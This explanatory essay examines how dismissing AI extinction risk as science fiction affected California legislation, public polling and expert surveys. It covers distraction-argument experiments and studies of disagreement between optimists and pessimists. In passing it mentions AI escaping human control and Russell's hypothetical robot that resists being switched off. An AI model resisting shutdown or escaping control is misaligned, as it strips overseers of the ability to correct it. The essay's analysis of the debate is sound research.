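Within a year of vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed another bill about AI systems escaping human control. The same legislator wrote both bills and the dangers they addressed were similar, but the second imposed much lighter duties. This suggests that the charge of science fiction did not decide the fate of SB 1047, and that the burden on companies mattered more than whether the danger was real. The comparison is imperfect, because the evidence had grown in the meantime and Newsom now had a report from experts he had chosen.

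The opponents' choice of arguments suggests the same thing. Midha talked about Skynet on his firm's podcast, where he wanted listeners to call their representatives, but the firm's formal letter to Wiener was mostly about legal costs, perjury, vague wording, interstate commerce and Chinese competition. The two kinds of argument are hard to separate completely, though. In the letter, the firm called the bill's benefits to California "essentially nil", partly because existing law bans bioweapons and large cyberattacks. Anyone who thought AI made such attacks much more likely would have expected larger benefits.

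The framing may have had more effect before the bill reached the governor. It gave start-up founders a simple reason to be angry about a long technical bill, and it gave members of Congress a respectable way to oppose a safety measure from their own party. In Lofgren's letter, "science fiction" became "hypothetical existential risks", and then a demand for "demonstrable" ones. Newsom could accept that demand while rejecting the view that there was no problem. Industry money helped to spread the message, but nobody can say how many votes or letters it produced without the lobbyists' records.

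In Washington, competition with China explains more of the policy on open models than the science-fiction framing does. It was a main reason for the Action Plan to promote American open models, and in 2026 it became a reason to consider restricting Chinese ones. Neither policy depends on a view about extinction. Competition does not reliably help open models, either. The government has a reason to encourage developers to publish weights if it wants American models to spread abroad, but it may want the best weights withheld if it worries about what China's army could learn from them.

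## What the framing did to public and expert opinion

People on both sides of the dispute make confident claims about how its language has affected opinion. Critics of extinction warnings say that talk of doom distracts people from the harm AI already does. People who fear a catastrophe say that ridicule stops others from taking it seriously. Some researchers also complain that labels such as "doomer" have split their field into hostile camps. Researchers have tested the first claim in an experiment, but the evidence on the other two comes from polls and surveys, which cannot isolate the effect of a word.

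### The distraction argument

In June 2023 the journal Nature ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Gebru and Mitchell have argued along the same lines, and so has Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, so the argument has served both critics of the industry and a company that published open weights. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it as follows:

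1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they advocate self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI.
3. So it distracts from those harms.

They find little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI did soar, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that and for much of the worry about extinction. Executives signed the extinction statement, but so did many academics and others with nothing to sell. The second premise is also doubtful, because extra money could pay for work on both present and future problems. The philosopher Huw Price asks in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why people shouldn't care about both.

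Legislators and funders have limited time and money, so attention to extinction could come at the expense of present harms. The record from 2023 is mixed on whether it did. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. The British summit at Bletchley Park a few days later devoted three of its four discussions of risk to subjects such as misuse and loss of control. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, after giving it $1 million over three years in 2021. Gebru might have received more if nobody had been talking about extinction, but there is no sign that she lost her funding.

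### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the warnings distract individual readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Some participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ between groups in subject but not tone.

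Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. In the first and third experiments, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction argument is right, the headlines should also have lowered ratings of immediate harms. The table shows their effect on those ratings. The p-value is roughly how often chance alone would produce an effect this large, adjusted for the number of tests.

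| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

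The only result that suggests distraction is the fall in perceived impact in the second experiment, and it did not recur in the third, which had more participants. Participants in the third experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

Hoes does not seem to have wanted to vindicate the doomers. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects to her calling existential risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper, but notes that any bias she had would probably have run against her finding.

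The experiments are limited because five headlines are few compared with years of news coverage. Participants could also rate one worry higher without rating another lower, but a legislature with a crowded timetable cannot always give one issue more attention without giving another less. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The headlines also contained warnings, not dismissals, so the experiments do not show how readers respond when they see the warnings mocked.

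### Public concern about extinction since 2023

No study appears to have isolated the effect of the word "doomer", or of calling a warning science fiction. A simple experiment could do this by showing one group a warning alone, a second group the same warning with a dismissive reply, and a third group the warning with a polite reply that makes the same objection. Until someone runs one, the best available evidence comes from polls that repeat the same question over time, which show whether concern fell while prominent people were ridiculing it.

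The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned, if at all, they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". It first asked a very large sample in April 2023, days after the pause letter (YouGov, 2023), and repeated the question that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI* reports the result for late 2024.

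| Date | Adults surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November to December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |

The ten-point fall is too large to be sampling error, and it came when LeCun, Ng and Andreessen were most dismissive. But there was a similar dip on a question that does not mention extinction. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. People may simply have become used to chatbots for a while.

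Concern that AI could cause human extinction then recovered. YouGov found it rising between March and June 2025. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned by September 2026, up from 42% in 2023, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Ridicule hardly let up during this period, when Sacks accused Anthropic of fearmongering and Huang called the idea of AI ending humanity complete nonsense. If ridicule reduces concern, other factors have outweighed its effect among liberals.

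The framing may have persuaded conservatives more than liberals, since conservatives are more likely to trust Sacks and Trump. But liberals may also have become more worried because an administration they distrust was promoting AI, and the poll cannot separate these explanations.

The wording of YouGov's question is also a problem. People can be "concerned" about extinction because they think it likely, or because it would be terrible even if they think it very unlikely. Polls that ask about likelihood get widely varying answers. Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023 and estimated that only 9% thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely, and 22% within 50 years. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports a much higher figure from a Yahoo and YouGov survey of October 2025, while Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think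 AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a lower one for registered voters the following summer. The table adds two polls from September 2026, one for Politico, described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), and one by Quinnipiac University, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo and YouGov, October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
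| Yahoo and YouGov, October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to become too advanced for humans to control | 63% |
| The Argument, May to June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico, September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

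Differences between the questions probably explain most of the gap between the third and fifth rows, which make fear of extinction appear to have nearly tripled over one summer. Still, the table makes it hard to argue that Americans regard the danger as a fantasy.

Voters may not take the risk of extinction from AI seriously in practice. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues, and 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but did not give AI that priority. Ridicule might contribute to this by making extinction embarrassing to raise with a candidate. But voters also tend to choose on prices and healthcare when they believe that nuclear war is possible, and few people dismiss nuclear war as science fiction.

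### September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, according to SmarterArticles. His post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives" drew more than 110 million views on X (Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then backed him publicly. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Many people saw his post as a blunder or as fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's share offering. Axios pointed out that Hinton, Musk and Amodei had been giving similar figures for years. It added that researchers use a figure like 10% to express great uncertainty, but that nobody would board an aircraft with those odds.

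Attention certainly surged, but it is much less clear that belief did. The polls taken that month mostly used new wording to ask about extinction, so their results can't be compared with earlier ones. Two questions about AI in general do allow a comparison. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). With 1,277 respondents, a change of three points could easily be chance. Quinnipiac found 53% expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Perhaps so many people were already worried that few were left for Coxon's post to persuade. Similarly, most of the audience at the 2023 Munk Debate arrived believing in the threat, and only about 3% switched sides.

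Americans also worried more about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous agents (33%), according to a Quinnipiac poll. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order. Reassuring the public about open models would therefore mean dealing mainly with misuse, which comparisons with *Terminator* do not address.

### What AI researchers believe

AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly surveyed researchers who published at leading machine-learning conferences. It asks them how likely the long-run effect of human-level AI is to be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example.

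| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | About 15% | 5% |

Researchers' median estimate of the risk stayed the same from before the argument about doomers became famous until well after it began. These estimates are unreliable guesses. In the 2023 survey, researchers asked about the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment from AI gave a median of 5%. Others were asked about the chance of the same outcome resulting specifically from humans' inability to control AI, and they gave a median of 10%, although the narrower event cannot be more probable than the broader one.

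The low response rate could also skew the results, because worried researchers may be more willing to respond. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If every researcher who did not reply would have given a lower figure, the share in the whole field would be only about 6% to 8%. That assumption is far too extreme, but the survey does not show where the true share lies between these two ranges.

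"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" shows that "doomer" is a poor description of many people it might be applied to. About two-thirds of the AI researchers surveyed thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two groups, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Of all the experts surveyed, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Russell's example of a robot that resists being switched off because it could no longer fetch the coffee. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such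 concepts.

Field suggests that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. That would help if ignorance causes the lack of concern, but lack of concern could also cause the ignorance, since people rarely study a danger they consider silly. If they consider it silly because respected colleagues laugh at it, then ridicule is discouraging them from studying the risk, as its critics say. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish these possibilities, and 111 people are a small part of the field. Knowing the concepts doesn't always lead to concern either, since LeCun has argued with Russell at length about one of them and is still unconcerned.

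### Where the arguments part

If optimists and pessimists valued different things, more evidence would do little to bring them together. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) looked for the source of the disagreement in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, from 2018 to March 2026. It used language models to break each guest's case into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones, and to sort the premises into five types: definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and values. DeepSeek and Claude did each task separately, and GPT-4.1 combined their work.

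Koçak and colleagues then used the models to pair optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones, look for contradictions between their premises, and separate root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root were resolved. Because guests state far more factual premises than value premises, the researchers compared each type's share of the disagreements with its share of the premises.

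| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The guests disagree mainly about what AI will do and why, and much less about present facts or values. One of the model-generated comparisons pairs LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they differ on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and on whether good AI systems could make a failure recoverable. LeCun says that countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs, and Yampolskiy replies that nobody could try again after extinction.

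Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, which is good evidence for the first stage but weaker evidence for the later one, in which models decided what each disagreement was really about. About three-quarters of the conclusions also relied on at least one unstated premise that the models had to supply, and people often leave their values unstated. The guests were all chosen by one podcaster, and they may reason differently in private. Still, Koçak and colleagues note that an earlier project, which kept opposing experts in discussion for months, also traced their disagreement to forecasts and causes. That project produced little agreement, so a dispute about the future can be nearly as hard to resolve as one about values.

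### Labels and camps

Values matter more in the dispute between researchers who study AI's present harms and those who study its future ones. Bristow and colleagues say that the first group gives priority to people who already bear the heaviest burdens, while the second tries to protect the greatest number, including future generations. They also trace many of the disputes between the groups to the factual question of how likely an AI agent is to escape control. Someone who thinks escape is nearly impossible will tend to doubt the motives of anyone who raises money to prevent it.

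Even the polite terms in this debate cause problems. If "safety" means only preventing extinction, it excludes harms such as a wrongful arrest caused by a biased algorithm. Calling present harms "near-term" can make the people who study them sound short-sighted, although discrimination will persist for a long time.

Bristow and colleagues worry about what political scientists call sorting, in which people's opinions on separate questions line up until each person belongs wholly to one side. They base this warning on climate change and COVID-19, but do not measure whether labels cause sorting among AI researchers. The tensions also predate the popularity of the label "doomer". Koçak and colleagues similarly fear that disagreements about forecasts will become conflicts of identity that evidence can no longer resolve. YouGov's figures for liberals and conservatives may be an early sign of this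 among the public, though in Politico's poll 17% of each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

When opinions are less sorted into camps, there are more "surprising validators", people who make one side's view credible to its opponents because they do not belong to that side. Z.AI can tell other open-model developers that catastrophic misuse is worth planning for without sounding like a competitor who wants them banned. Scott Alexander can tell people who fear a takeover to leave open weights alone. Audiences are less receptive to either if they first ask whether the speaker is a doomer.
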